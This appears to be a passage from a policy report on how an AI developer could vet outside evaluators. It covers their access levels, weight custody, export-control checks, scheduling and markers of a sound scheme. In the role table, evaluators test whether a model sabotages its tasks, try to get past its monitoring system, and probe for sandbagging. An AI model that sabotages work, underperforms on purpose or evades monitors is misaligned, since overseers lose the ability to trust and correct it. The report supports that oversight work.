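| Team lead, US citizen | Interviews staff, reads incident records and writes the report | Documents, no model | Basic | Ordinary office | April 2, after fact-checking |
| Behavior tester, US citizen | Tests whether the model sabotages its tasks | Black-box | Basic | Ordinary office | March 19 |
| Monitoring tester, Indian citizen | Tries to get past the monitoring system | Black-box, plus the monitoring code and test logs | Middle | Office beside the monitoring team | March 19 |
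| Fine-tuning specialist, US citizen | Retrains the model to recover suppressed abilities | Grey-box, through an interface that hides the weights | Middle | Locked project room | March 17 |
| Interpretability researcher, Canadian | Trains probes to detect sandbagging | White-box, including the weights | Deepest | Isolated room, with a custodian | March 12 |

Only the Canadian evaluator needs direct access to the weights, because her tools don't work through the developer's interface. She therefore undergoes the most thorough vetting, and one of the developer's custodians stays in the room with her and reviews her results before they leave the room. A developer that followed RAND's two highest security levels would have to build a better interface or go without her test.

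Export-control law treats the Indian engineer like a citizen because he has a green card, so his nationality doesn't limit which code he may read. The Canadian's nationality might, so the developer's lawyers should confirm before March 1 that she needs no license for the technical data she will see, and write down what she may open. Just Security recommends technology control plans for this purpose, and a one-page plan would be enough for one visitor.

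On January 11, the organization submits the five names and a reserve for the interpretability work. The basic checks take a few days and the middle ones perhaps two weeks. The deepest check, which has to reach referees in Canada, finishes on February 19, leaving a week for an appeal. These times are guesses, but they are shorter than the wait for a Secret clearance. At the average processing time for contractors, an application submitted on January 11 would get an answer on July 27, and neither of the two non-citizens could apply.

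Limiting the deepest check to one person also makes the team less likely to lose someone by mistake. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of honest people, using it on all five would give a 23% chance of losing at least one. Using it only on the Canadian reduces that chance to 5%, although losing her would end the most important test unless the reserve could take over.

The evaluator's access ends a week before her visit does, which leaves her time to analyze the results outside the isolated room. The schedule may prove too tight, as METR and Redwood's did at OpenAI, so the contract should let the team lead request a short extension and get an answer within one working day.

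### Signs of a sound scheme

An outsider could judge such a scheme without seeing anyone's private file by looking for the following evidence:

- The developer published its access levels, checks and grounds for refusal before anyone applied.
- Everyone who faced the deepest check had direct access to weights or was a named reserve for someone who did.
- Someone whom the developer does not employ can overturn a refusal before the assessment is due to start.
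- The developer reports how many evaluators it refused or delayed, and whether each replacement could perform the same test.
- An inspector who does not answer to the company's security chief has examined the secure room.
- The access logs show that every account closed on its end date or has a recorded extension.
- The evaluators' report names any test they dropped because of vetting or restricted access.
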